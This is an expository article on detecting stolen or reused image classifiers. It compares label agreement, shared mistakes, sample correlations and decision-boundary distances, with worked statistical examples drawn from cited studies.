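# Detecting stolen or reused neural-network classifiers by comparing decision boundaries

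## The problem of telling a derived classifier from an independent one

A neural-network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, most often images, into a fixed set of classes. Training a good one takes labelled data, computing time and skilled labour, but the result is a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell whether one classifier was derived from another. In the usual case, an owner sells access to a classifier as an online service, and a rival service later appears that does the same job suspiciously well. The owner wants to know whether the rival's classifier, the suspect model, was derived from the original or built independently. Often the owner can only send inputs to the suspect model and read its answers.

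A derived model is made from the owner's model in any way, and an independent model is trained without using it. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), which compares labels at points near the edge between classes, considers two people who train the same network design on the same public data. Training starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and can end with many different sets of weights, so the two people get different models. Both models are independent, and a test must not identify either as derived from the other. This is the hard part of the problem because the two models will still agree on most inputs.

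A classifier can be derived from another without being stolen, because a licence may permit reuse. *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats authorisation as a non-technical question.

### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

For an input $x$, a classifier with $c$ classes computes one raw score per class, $Z_1(x), \dots, Z_c(x)$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

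$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

The top label is the class with the largest score. Softmax converts logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and horse into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is "cat". Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so logits and probabilities always give the same label. Adding the same number to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so nobody can recover the exact logits from the probabilities. The label alone gives much less information, since it shows only which class scored highest.

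The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Write $M(x)$ for the largest logit at $x$. The boundary, as Cao and colleagues define it, is then the set

$$B = \{x : M(x) = Z_i(x) = Z_j(x) \ \text{for two different classes } i \text{ and } j\}$$

The condition on $M(x)$ excludes ties for second place, which have no effect on the label.

A classifier with two classes, cat and dog, can be pictured on a sheet of paper where each point is an input. The difference $Z_{cat}(x) - Z_{dog}(x)$ is positive over part of the sheet and negative over the rest, and the boundary is the line, usually crooked, where it equals zero. Training examples constrain this line where they are dense, since it has to pass between the cats and the dogs. The line can vary much more in areas without examples, so a second classifier trained from another random start can have a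 different line there and still give every ordinary photograph the same label. Real inputs have many more than two coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and the boundary is a surface in that space. A tester has to search for the boundary because it takes up a negligible share of the space, and points sampled at random would hardly ever hit it.

The usual tool for the search is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model changes its label. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) write the search as an optimisation problem. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$, the solution is the $\hat{x}$ that minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$ subject to $f(\hat{x}) \neq y$. Security researchers study adversarial examples mainly as attacks, because the alteration can be too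 small for a person to notice. They are useful for ownership testing because the altered input has just crossed the decision boundary, so it shows where the boundary runs near $x$.

### How one model comes from another

There are at least eight ways to derive a model from an owner's model. Luan and colleagues describe most of them, as do Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *ModelDiff*. Yang and colleagues add adversarial training.

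| Route | What the copier does | Starts from the owner's weights? | Architecture and classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Runs the file unchanged | Yes | Same |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model a little further, usually in small steps | Yes | Same |
| Pruning | Removes the least important weights or channels, then usually fine-tunes | Yes | Same classes, sometimes a thinner network |
| Quantization | Stores weights with less precision, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals | Yes | Same |
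| Adversarial training | Trains further on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples | Yes | Same |
| Transfer learning | Replaces the last layer and trains for a new task | Yes, apart from the last layer | New classes |
| Distillation | Trains a new, usually smaller network to reproduce the model's outputs, sometimes its internal features too | No | Same classes, any architecture |
| Model extraction | Queries the model and trains a new network on the answers | No | Usually the same classes, any architecture |

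Copiers can combine these routes. Adversarial training is a particular concern because it moves the boundary in the places that a test built on adversarial examples measures.

Someone who wants to reuse the owner's weights needs the model file. An insider may sell it, or the owner may publish the model for academic use and somebody may fine-tune it into a commercial product, a case described in *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Extraction requires only a customer's access. The copier submits many images, records the model's answers and uses them as training labels for a new model. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers. It distinguishes two measures of success, accuracy (the share of test inputs that the new model labels correctly)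 and fidelity (the share on which it gives the same label as the original, right or wrong). A copier who wants only a working product may not care about fidelity.

Whether an extracted model is "derived" depends on the definition. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even when one learned from the other's outputs. This definition is useless to an owner whose product has been cloned through its own query interface, and work on classifier ownership generally counts extraction as derivation. The weight-based definition also treats some innocent models as dependent. If two firms each fine-tune the same public network, their weights are statistically dependent, although neither firm has taken anything from the other. An owner who began from a public network should therefore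 expect some similarity even in models that were not copied from theirs.

### What the tester can see

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, order the kinds of access a tester may have to a suspect model by how much the model returns. With label-only access, the tester gets just the top label. Some services return the few highest-ranked labels, and others return the probabilities or logits for every class. More rarely, the tester can obtain gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as each part of the input changes. Full access to the weights provides all of this. Papers use the term "black-box" loosely. The black box of Luan and colleagues returns all the probabilities, while that of Cao and colleagues returns one label, so a method designed for the first may not run on the second. The owner normally has full access to their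 own model and its training data.

If both sets of weights are available, the obvious test is to subtract one from the other. This fails against even a lazy disguise, for a reason that Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, sets out. Take a small network that computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$, where $\phi$ acts on each hidden unit separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the hidden units. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^{\top}$. Then

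$$W_2P^{\top}\phi(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\phi(W_1x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$$

since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. The weights have changed places and the output is the same for every input. A layer of $d$ units allows $d!$ such reorderings, which for ten units is already 3,628,800, and the counts multiply across layers.

Better weight tests exist. Among 21 language models of one architecture, Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments). Shuffling the hidden units defeats their first test. Their second test matches up the units before comparing them, and it withstood both shuffling and changes of architecture, but it doesn't give exact error probabilities. A tester who has both models' weights should compare them. But these tests require access to the weights, and they can't detect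 an extracted model, because it never contained the owner's weights.

A shared architecture is poor evidence too. Li and colleagues point out that unrelated developers use the same published designs, while distillation can produce a closely related model with a different structure. That leaves behaviour, meaning the answers the two models give to the same inputs. A tester can compare behaviour across architectures, but, as *A Zest of LIME* notes, the result depends heavily on which inputs the tester picks.

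### Watermarks and fingerprints

An owner can watermark a model during training. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a watermark stored in the weights. The owner trains the model to minimise $\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda\mathcal{L}_R$, where $\mathcal{L}_0$ measures errors on the task and $\mathcal{L}_R$ measures how far a secret readout of the weights is from a chosen string of bits. To read the string back, the owner needs the suspect model's weights. In another kind of watermark, the owner trains the model to give prearranged labels to a set of odd inputs, and can check for those labels through queries alone.

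Watermarking alters the classifier and can make it less accurate. Cao and colleagues, who were arguing for an alternative, cite a 0.5% loss in accuracy from embedding 20 watermark inputs in a classifier for ImageNet, a large image collection. That is about half of what a well-known redesign of the network architecture gained, which was about 1%. An owner also cannot watermark a model that is already in use without retraining it.

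To fingerprint a finished classifier, the owner chooses a set of inputs and records the classifier's answers to them. A suspect model that gives similar answers may be derived from the original. Fingerprinting doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy and works on models that have already been trained. Its weakness, as Godinot and colleagues stress, is that it has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms. Because nobody planted the pattern of answers, the only way to learn how often independent models share it is to collect independent models and count.

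### What a test must achieve

Godinot and colleagues make four demands on a test:

- Effectiveness: it flags an exact copy.
- Robustness: it still flags the model after modification, for instance by pruning, fine-tuning or extraction.
- Uniqueness: it clears models that did not come from the owner's.
- Efficiency: it needs few queries to the suspect model and few data samples.

Robustness and uniqueness are in tension, since a test can be perfectly robust by flagging every model, or perfectly unique by flagging none. The formal definition in the same paper requires a test to return the right verdict with probability above 2/3, both when the two models are identical and when they differ. Under this definition, a copy with a single pruned weight counts as a different model and should be cleared, so the definition does not capture robustness. Yang and colleagues instead require the fingerprint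 to hold for every model derived from the owner's and fail for every independent one. This is closer to what an owner wants, but both sets are infinite, so in practice researchers check the property on a few dozen models of each kind.

Using fewer queries matters because queries cost money and many unusual ones may alert the service's operator. Query budgets range from about 100 to 128,000, depending on the method.

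Nearly all the methods follow three steps, which Godinot and colleagues call query sampling, representation and detection. The tester first chooses the inputs, which may be ordinary images, adversarial examples, or images that the owner's model gets wrong. This last choice is simple but often works as well as the elaborate ones. The tester then puts each model's answers into a form that can be compared, either the list of labels or something less direct, such as how much the output changes when an image is altered. Finally, the tester computes the distance between the two representations and compares it with a threshold.

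To set the threshold, a tester needs control models of known origin, because a similarity score shows little on its own. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing open models through their weights, reports that people argued for days over a similarity of 0.927 in a dispute about the origins of Pangu, a language model from Huawei. The score became informative only when someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs of models.

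### The detection rate at 5%

Any threshold trades missed copies against false accusations, so a fair comparison of two tests has to hold one of these fixed. The detection rate at 5% is the share of derived models that a test flags when its threshold allows it to flag at most 5% of independent models. (Papers write it TPR@5%, for true positive rate.)

Suppose a tester has 20 independent and 10 derived models and scores each by its matching rate, the share of fingerprint inputs on which it gives the same label as the owner's model. Of the independent models, 19 score 0.62 or less and one scores 0.71. A 5% false-accusation rate allows one of the 20 to be wrongly accused, so the tester can set the threshold at 0.63. The derived models score 1.00, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.79, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.41. Eight of them reach the threshold, so the detection rate is 80%. Allowing no false accusations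 would require a threshold above 0.71, which would lower the detection rate to 70%.

The precision of a measured false-accusation rate depends on how many independent models are tested. Cao and colleagues had 80 for each of their two smaller image datasets but only ten for ImageNet, where a single false accusation would make the rate 10%.

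## Comparing labels on ordinary inputs, and why agreement is a weak sign

The simplest way to compare two classifiers is to give both the same ordinary images and count how often their labels match. Write $f$ for the owner's model, $h$ for the suspect model and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the images in the reference set. The agreement rate is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = h(x_i)]$$

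where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The complement, $d = 1 - A$, is the share of images on which the labels differ. Researchers call it the Hamming distance.

In *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues prove that the probability that two classifiers disagree behaves much like a distance. It is the same in both directions, and the distance between two classifiers is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. It can be zero even when the classifiers have different weights, as with a network and its shuffled copy. The true labelling also counts as a classifier, and a model's distance from it is the model's error rate.

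### How much two good classifiers must agree

Suppose the owner's model has accuracy $a$ and the suspect model has accuracy $b$. Going from one to the other through the true labels gives $d \leq (1-a) + (1-b)$, so

$$A \geq a + b - 1$$

If two independent models each mislabel 50 of 1,000 images, they make errors on at most 100 images between them. Both give the true label on the rest, so they agree on at least 90% of the images. For any two models with accuracies $a$ and $b$, agreement also cannot exceed $1 - |a - b|$, because on at least a fraction $|a - b|$ of all inputs, the more accurate model is right and the other is wrong.

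Two models have the lowest agreement their accuracies allow only if they never err on the same image, and real models often do. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 standard ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. (This measure is slightly higher than the agreement rate because it also counts images where the models give different wrong labels.) *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found, on three collections of small images, that networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds disagreed on about as many test images as each of them got wrong. By that rule, two such networks with 95% accuracy agree on about 95% of images, while the lowest possible agreement is 90%.

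| Accuracy of both models | Lowest possible agreement | Both right or both wrong, if errors are independent | Agreement if the models disagree as often as they err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 99% | 98% | 98.0% | 99% |

Every column rises with accuracy, so the agreement rate is less useful to an owner when the classifiers are more accurate. At 99% accuracy, all independent models have agreement rates between 98% and 100%, which leaves the owner only a two-point range in which to distinguish a derived model of the same accuracy.

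Better models mostly get the same images right as weaker ones, plus some more, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared pairs of ImageNet models. The weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

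A tester can correct for accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, do so with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to compare two people's judgements. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and let $c_{exp} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ be the share expected from independent errors. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

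Kappa is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same images. The averages from Mania and colleagues give a kappa of about 0.6. Geirhos and colleagues found values as high as 0.793 among different networks, with the highest between an 18-layer and a 121-layer design on 160 line drawings.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a model of copying that helps to interpret such numbers. In this model, one classifier repeats the other's response with a fixed probability and otherwise responds independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals that probability. A tester would therefore expect a kappa of 0.79 from a model that copied 79% of its responses, yet these two networks were trained separately. The figure may not carry over to ordinary images, because line drawings are unfamiliar to networks trained on photographs. Still, correcting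 for accuracy does not make separately trained models look independent, because they tend to find the same images hard.

### How many queries a small difference takes

Suppose that independent models agree with the owner's model on 90% of images and that a rough extraction produces a derived model that agrees on 93%. The tester sends $n$ random images and flags the suspect model if its agreement rate exceeds a threshold. For 5% false accusations, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard errors above 0.90. For 90% detection, it must lie 1.282 standard errors below 0.93. Both conditions hold when

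$$0.90 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{n}} = 0.93 - 1.282\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{n}}$$

which gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.300 + 1.282 \times 0.255}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 750$$

The threshold is then about 91.8%, or 689 matches out of 750. With only 100 queries, the tester would have to demand 96 matches to keep false accusations below 5%, and the derived model would reach that number only about 16% of the time.

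Many owners could make 750 queries. The larger problem is that the calculation assumes every independent model agrees with the owner's model on exactly 90% of images. Real independent models differ in accuracy and training, so one might agree on 91% of images and another on 95%. More queries would give a more precise estimate of each model's agreement rate, but they wouldn't show that a model at 93% was derived and one at 94% was independent.

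### The result depends on the reference set

How often two models agree depends on the distribution that the inputs come from. In *Rashomon Alignment*, Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026) define agreement relative to that distribution, and compare held-out real data with points spread evenly over the whole input space. In one of their two-dimensional examples, two classifiers of different types were both 94% accurate but agreed on only 45% of the space. They also trained pairs of decision trees on 92 small datasets. For several datasets, the trees agreed on more than 80% of the real data but on less than 30% of the evenly spread points.

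Two classifiers can also agree more on the plane than on the test data. Another pair in the same paper gave the same label over 95% of the plane, but their accuracies differed by 12 points, so by the ceiling above they agreed on at most 88% of the test data. Their disagreements lay in thin bands that happened to contain many test points.

Training constrains how both models label ordinary images, but sampling points evenly from the input space is not a practical alternative, because an image with random pixel values looks like static. The choice of ordinary images also strongly affects the agreement rate. In the collection that Mania and colleagues studied, 27.8% of the images were labelled correctly by all 66 models, so any two of those models would agree on every image in a reference set drawn only from that 27.8%. Because an owner could get a high agreement rate by choosing easy images,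 the control models have to label the same images as the suspect model.

### Keeping only the owner's mistakes

When two models both label an image correctly, the content of the image is enough to explain the match. A shared wrong label is harder to explain this way, particularly when there are many wrong labels to choose from. One simple fix is therefore to compare the models only on ordinary images that the owner's model gets wrong.

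Godinot and colleagues call their version the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The owner draws labelled images until their own model mislabels one, then sends that image to the suspect model. If the suspect model gives the same wrong label, the test flags it as derived from the owner's model. Otherwise, the test clears it. In practice, the owner repeats this over many images. The test requires only the suspect model's output labels and the correct labels for the images, not gradients or a search for the decision boundary.

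The gain over random images can be calculated. Let $\delta_C$ be the chance that one such query clears the suspect model, which is the probability that it gives a different label on an image the owner's model got wrong. Disagreements between the models can fall on images that the owner's model got right or on images that it got wrong. If the owner's model was right and the models disagree, the suspect model must be wrong, so disagreements of this kind make up at most $1-b$ of all inputs. At least $d - (1-b)$ must then fall on the owner's mistakes. These mistakes make up $1-a$ of all inputs, so

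$$\delta_C \geq \frac{d - (1-b)}{1-a}$$

Suppose the owner's model and an independent model are each 90% accurate ($a = b = 0.90$) and disagree on 15% of images ($d = 0.15$). Among 1,000 images, they disagree on 150. The owner's model is right on at most 100 of those, because the independent model must be wrong on each one and makes only 100 mistakes. At least 50 disagreements therefore fall on the owner's 100 mistakes, so an image drawn at random from those mistakes has at least a 0.5 chance of clearing the independent model by getting a different label. An image drawn from the whole set has a 0.15 chance. If the tester flags a model only when every label matches, querying five of the owner's mistakes reduces the chance of a false accusation to at most about 3%. With random images, it takes 19 queries to get below 5%.

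The bound is looser than it needs to be. It allows all 100 of the suspect model's errors to fall on images that the owner's model got right. In that case the suspect model would be right on all of the owner's mistakes, and the two would disagree on 200 images, not 150. To account for this, let $e$ be the share of inputs on which only the owner's model is wrong and $w$ the share on which both are wrong with different labels. The share on which only the suspect model is wrong must be $e + a - b$, so $d = 2e + w + a - b$. Since $e + w$ is at least half of $2e + w$,

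$$\delta_C \geq \frac{d + b - a}{2(1-a)}$$

which is 0.75 in the example. The improvement matters most for networks trained in the same way, which disagree about as often as they err. With $a = b = 0.90$ and $d = 0.10$, the bound of Godinot and colleagues falls to zero, while this one still gives 0.5.

The detection guarantee covers only exact copies, which repeat every mistake and so are always flagged. There is no theorem on how many mistakes survive fine-tuning, pruning or extraction, and fine-tuning can remove them simply by making the model more accurate. If a copier fine-tunes a model from 90% to 95% accuracy, the copy makes only 50 errors per 1,000 images, so it can repeat at most half of the original's 100. An independent model trained in the same way as the owner's could repeat just as many. Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several queries, which the fine-tuned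 copy could well escape.

The same authors measured $\delta_C$ for the model pairs in two published collections. The values for derived and independent models overlapped widely in Li and colleagues' collection but separated more cleanly in the other.

### Comparing correlations among a model's answers

The second of those collections comes from Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*. They also try to avoid images on which most models agree, and attribute this agreement to "common knowledge" shared by models trained for the same task. Their method, SAC (sample correlation), compares models by which pairs of images each one answers similarly, rather than by whether their labels match.

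The tester sends the same $n$ images to both models and records the probabilities that each returns. For each pair of images $i$ and $j$, the tester computes the similarity between one model's two answers, usually the cosine of the angle between them:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot o_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert\,\lVert o_j\rVert}$$

where $o_i$ is the list of probabilities for image $i$. This gives an $n \times n$ table for each model. The distance between the models is the average absolute difference between the two tables, and a small distance suggests derivation.

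Suppose the owner's model outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one image and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for another, which gives a similarity of 0.98. If the suspect model outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for the same images, its similarity is 0.54, and this pair of images adds the difference, about 0.45, to the sum before averaging. Each table compares a single model's outputs with each other, so the two models need not have the same classes.

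When a model returns only labels, Guan and colleagues turn each label into an artificial list of probabilities, giving most of the probability to the returned label and spreading the rest evenly over all classes. Each pair of images then has one of two similarity values, depending on whether their labels match, so the table records only which images the model puts in the same class. This is much less information than the real probabilities give, but it still doesn't depend on the names of the classes.

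SAC has two versions, which use different images. For SAC-w, the owner first trains several surrogates, which are distilled copies of the model, and keeps only the images that the original and all the surrogates get wrong. A mistake shared by every surrogate is more likely to appear in a thief's copy. The owner can also train independent models and drop the images that they also get wrong, so that the remaining mistakes are more specific to the owner's model.

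SAC-m avoids training surrogates. It uses CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, and may then flip the result. These composites are harder to classify, so independent models differ more on them. The composites don't need correct labels because the test never uses them. Preparing the fingerprint took 4.45 seconds for SAC-m and 2,380 seconds for SAC-w.

Guan and colleagues also ran the same correlation test on 100 ordinary images. For models extracted through labels, the chance that a derived model scored closer to the owner's model than an independent one did fell from 1.00 to 0.88. It was also 0.88 when they used only images that the owner's model misclassified, without surrogates. They attribute this second result to a shortage of images, since the misclassified ones had to come from a pool of 100. A small set of misclassified images may therefore do no better than ordinary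 images. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) applies the same test to face recognition.

### Fingerprinting with unmodified images

In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) use unmodified images, which they call benign inputs, and treat two situations separately. In the easier one, the tester already has a list of models that includes the suspect. The tester queries the suspect with the image expected to rule out the most candidates, then removes every model that would have answered differently. They tried this with 35 ImageNet models and their variants, more than 1,000 models in all. When the images could settle whether a suspect belonged to a given family, it took at most three queries, and usually one.

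The harder case is a suspect that may be an unknown variant of the owner's model. With label-only access, the tester reduces each answer to right or wrong. Let $Y$ stand for the owner's results and $Z$ for the suspect's. The distance is

$$D = 1 - \frac{I(Y;Z)}{\min(H(Y), H(Z))}$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about whether the owner's model will be right on an image drawn from the reference set. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ measures how much that uncertainty falls when the tester knows whether the suspect model was right. An exact copy has distance 0, and a model whose errors are unrelated to those of the owner's model has distance 1.

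Suppose the tester uses 100 images, half of which the owner's model gets right. If the suspect model is right on 40 of those 50 and wrong on 40 of the other 50, the distance is 0.72. If both counts are 45, the distance is 0.47. Unlike the Anna Karenina Heuristic, this test ignores which wrong label the suspect model gives, so mistaking a wolf for a fox counts the same as mistaking it for a husky. This discards evidence, but it leaves only four frequencies to estimate. When a service returns its top five labels, Maho and colleagues record the rank of the correct class, which gives 36 frequencies. With a few hundred queries or fewer, using the ranks made detection slightly worse.

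They also explain why the images should be neither too easy nor too hard. Every competent model labels an easy image correctly, so easy images lead to false accusations. Labels for very hard images are close to random, so even a slightly modified copy may give different ones, and the tester misses it. One of their compromises is a reference set of which the owner's model gets 30% right and 70% wrong. With 100 queries, this set raised the detection rate at 5% to 91%, from 79% with random images. Choosing the images on which many known models disagree most raised it further, but the tester needs all those models' labels in advance.

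These results cover variants made by slightly changing the weights or the input images. Maho and colleagues assume that the copier cannot train a model from scratch, so their experiments include no extracted models. They show that there is no useful theoretical limit on how far even a slightly changed variant can be from its original, although both may be accurate.

They also say that their method cannot handle classifiers with almost perfect accuracy. The Anna Karenina Heuristic has the same limitation, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time makes only about ten mistakes on 10,000 labelled images. This affects SAC-m less because it makes its own hard images.

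### When independent models share mistakes

All tests that compare mistakes assume that independent models make different ones. Wrong labels in the reference set break this assumption. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", two good models will both answer "dog", and the tester will count this as a shared mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of the test when the tester selects only images that the owner's model appears to get wrong. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong and the owner's model classifies those images correctly. If it appears to err on 5% of all images, the mislabelled ones make up a fifth of its apparent mistakes. If it appears to err on 2%, they make up half, and any competent independent model will match its answers on that half.

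*A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (2016) distinguishes mislabelling errors from representation errors and learner errors. A representation error occurs when the features available to the model don't contain enough information to tell the classes apart. A learner error occurs when the features are sufficient but the training procedure failed to find a solution. A better training procedure can remove only learner errors, so independent models that use the same features can be expected to share many of the other errors.

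Ambiguous images have a similar effect. A photograph may show both a desk and a computer when the reference set accepts only one answer, and separately trained models may well choose the same wrong one. Mania and colleagues found that all 66 models misclassified 4.7% of the ImageNet images. The average model was wrong on 24.4% of images, so almost a fifth of its mistakes were on images that every other model also got wrong. The models may have given different wrong labels, in which case they would not match under the Anna Karenina Heuristic. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses misclassification agreement, which would settle this. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong class on the images they both get wrong, corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa. An owner could compute it for independent control models before relying on shared mistakes.

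Shared errors are also weaker evidence when there are fewer classes. With 1,000 classes there are 999 ways to be wrong, but with two classes any two models that err on the same input must give the same wrong answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied a two-class task in which researchers used language models' internal activity to read verdicts on true and false claims. With one reading method, pairs from the same model family agreed on a wrong answer 9.8% of the time, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Models in the same family need not be derived from one another, but shared errors in this task were almost useless for telling related models from unrelated ones.

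Owners can reduce the problem by checking labels by hand and dropping images that independent control models get wrong in the same way. The control models need to resemble the likely suspects, because a rival who trained on the same public dataset, with the same labelling errors, is likely to share more of the owner's mistakes than one who collected new data. If the control models were all trained on other datasets, the tester will set the threshold too low and may falsely accuse that rival.

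## How far decision boundaries differ between independently trained models

Boundary-based tests assume that a derived model keeps its decision boundary close to the original's and that an independent model doesn't. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* by Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) reports strong similarities between the boundaries of networks that share an architecture and differ only in their random initialization. The clear differences it found were between architectures. Yet Yang and colleagues treat the second assumption as settled, and they cite this paper when they call boundaries highly model-specific, even among models trained on the same dataset.

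### Drawing the boundary near real images

Nobody can draw a surface in 3,072 dimensions, so Somepalli and colleagues look at flat slices through it. They pick three training images $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and take the differences $v_1 = x_2 - x_1$ and $v_2 = x_3 - x_1$. Removing from $v_2$ the part that runs along $v_1$ leaves a direction at right angles to $v_1$, and the points of the slice are then

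$$x_1 + \alpha v_1 + \beta\left(v_2 - \frac{v_2 \cdot v_1}{v_1 \cdot v_1}\,v_1\right)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coordinates on a map that extends slightly beyond the three images. Each point on the map is an image, a weighted mixture of the three. The researchers run the network on each image and colour its point by the predicted label. The decision boundaries are the lines where the colour changes.

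The slices pass through real images because the networks' predictions vary little elsewhere. One of their networks classified every image of random pixels as "bird". They also prove that a network whose output changes slowly enough as its input changes must give nearly the same output for most random-pixel images.

One study compared seven architectures, each trained three times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. On a two-dimensional slice of input space through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, all had similar class regions. The vision transformer (ViT) and the MLP-Mixer consistently classified part of the slice as "automobile", which the convolutional networks did not. Repeated runs of the same architecture produced similar regions.

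### How often retrained models agree on the slices

Somepalli and colleagues quantify this with a reproducibility score, the share of points on such slices to which two models give the same label. They estimate it from 500 slices of 2,500 points each. They liken it to an "intersection over union" score, but the formula divides by the number of points, so it is the agreement rate on an unusual reference set. It can therefore be compared with the agreement rate on ordinary images, which the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* also gives. The figures below are for networks with the same architecture and different random starts.

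| Architecture | Test images | Altered test images | Points on slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 (convolutional, very wide) | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| ViT | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Two independent ResNet-18 networks disagree on 4% of test images and 16% of slice points. Slices therefore give an owner more differences to compare, although the networks still agree on most slice points. Test images altered by random flips, crops, rotations, blurring and colour changes produce about as much disagreement as slices, without the need to construct slices. Repeated runs of the ViT and MLP-Mixer agreed less than those of the ResNet-18, but architecture may not be the only reason, because both were also much less accurate (about 75% and 82%, against 95%).

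The score also depends on the optimiser. For ResNet-18, it was 79.8% with Adam, 83.7% with plain stochastic gradient descent, and 87.2% when the researchers added sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. Width had a larger effect in one set of experiments, where they gave a fifth of the training images random wrong labels. Networks just wide enough to fit their training data had boundaries broken into many small regions that changed from run to run. The standard ResNet-18 is about six times as wide, and its boundaries were far more repeatable. This is unhelpful for owners, because the wide, well-trained networks most worth protecting are also the ones whose boundaries an honest rival is most likely to reproduce.

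The premise that independently trained models have different decision boundaries is better supported when their architectures differ. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. For each pair, they took images that both models label correctly, made adversarial examples against each model, and counted how many also fooled the other. Of 13 design features, the basic type of architecture contributed most to similarity. The paper criticises the slice score as too variable, even with many samples, but its result agrees with the slice-score result. A close match between boundaries is therefore better evidence of copying when the two models have different architectures.

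Somepalli and colleagues also tested whether distillation passes on the teacher's decision boundary. In almost every combination of architectures, the distilled student agreed with its teacher on more slice points than the same student network did when trained normally from the same starting weights, so distillation carries over some of the boundary. Because the comparison holds the student's architecture fixed, it doesn't rule out that an independent network with the teacher's architecture is closer to the teacher than a distilled student with a different one.

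### The gap between two boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, wanted to explain why an adversarial example made against one model so often fools another. They start at a data point $x$, walk in a straight line in direction $d$, and record how far they get before a model's label changes:

$$\text{MinDist}_d(f, x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : f(x + \epsilon d) \neq f(x)\}$$

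This is the boundary distance. The inter-boundary distance compares two models along the same line:

$$\text{InterDist}_d(f_1, f_2, x) = |\text{MinDist}_d(f_1, x) - \text{MinDist}_d(f_2, x)|$$

If one model's label changes after 1.6 units and the other's after 1.9, the inter-boundary distance is 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues measured it in three directions:

- The legitimate direction points to the nearest test example of another class.
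- The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made against the first model.
- The random direction points to a random input that the first model puts in another class.

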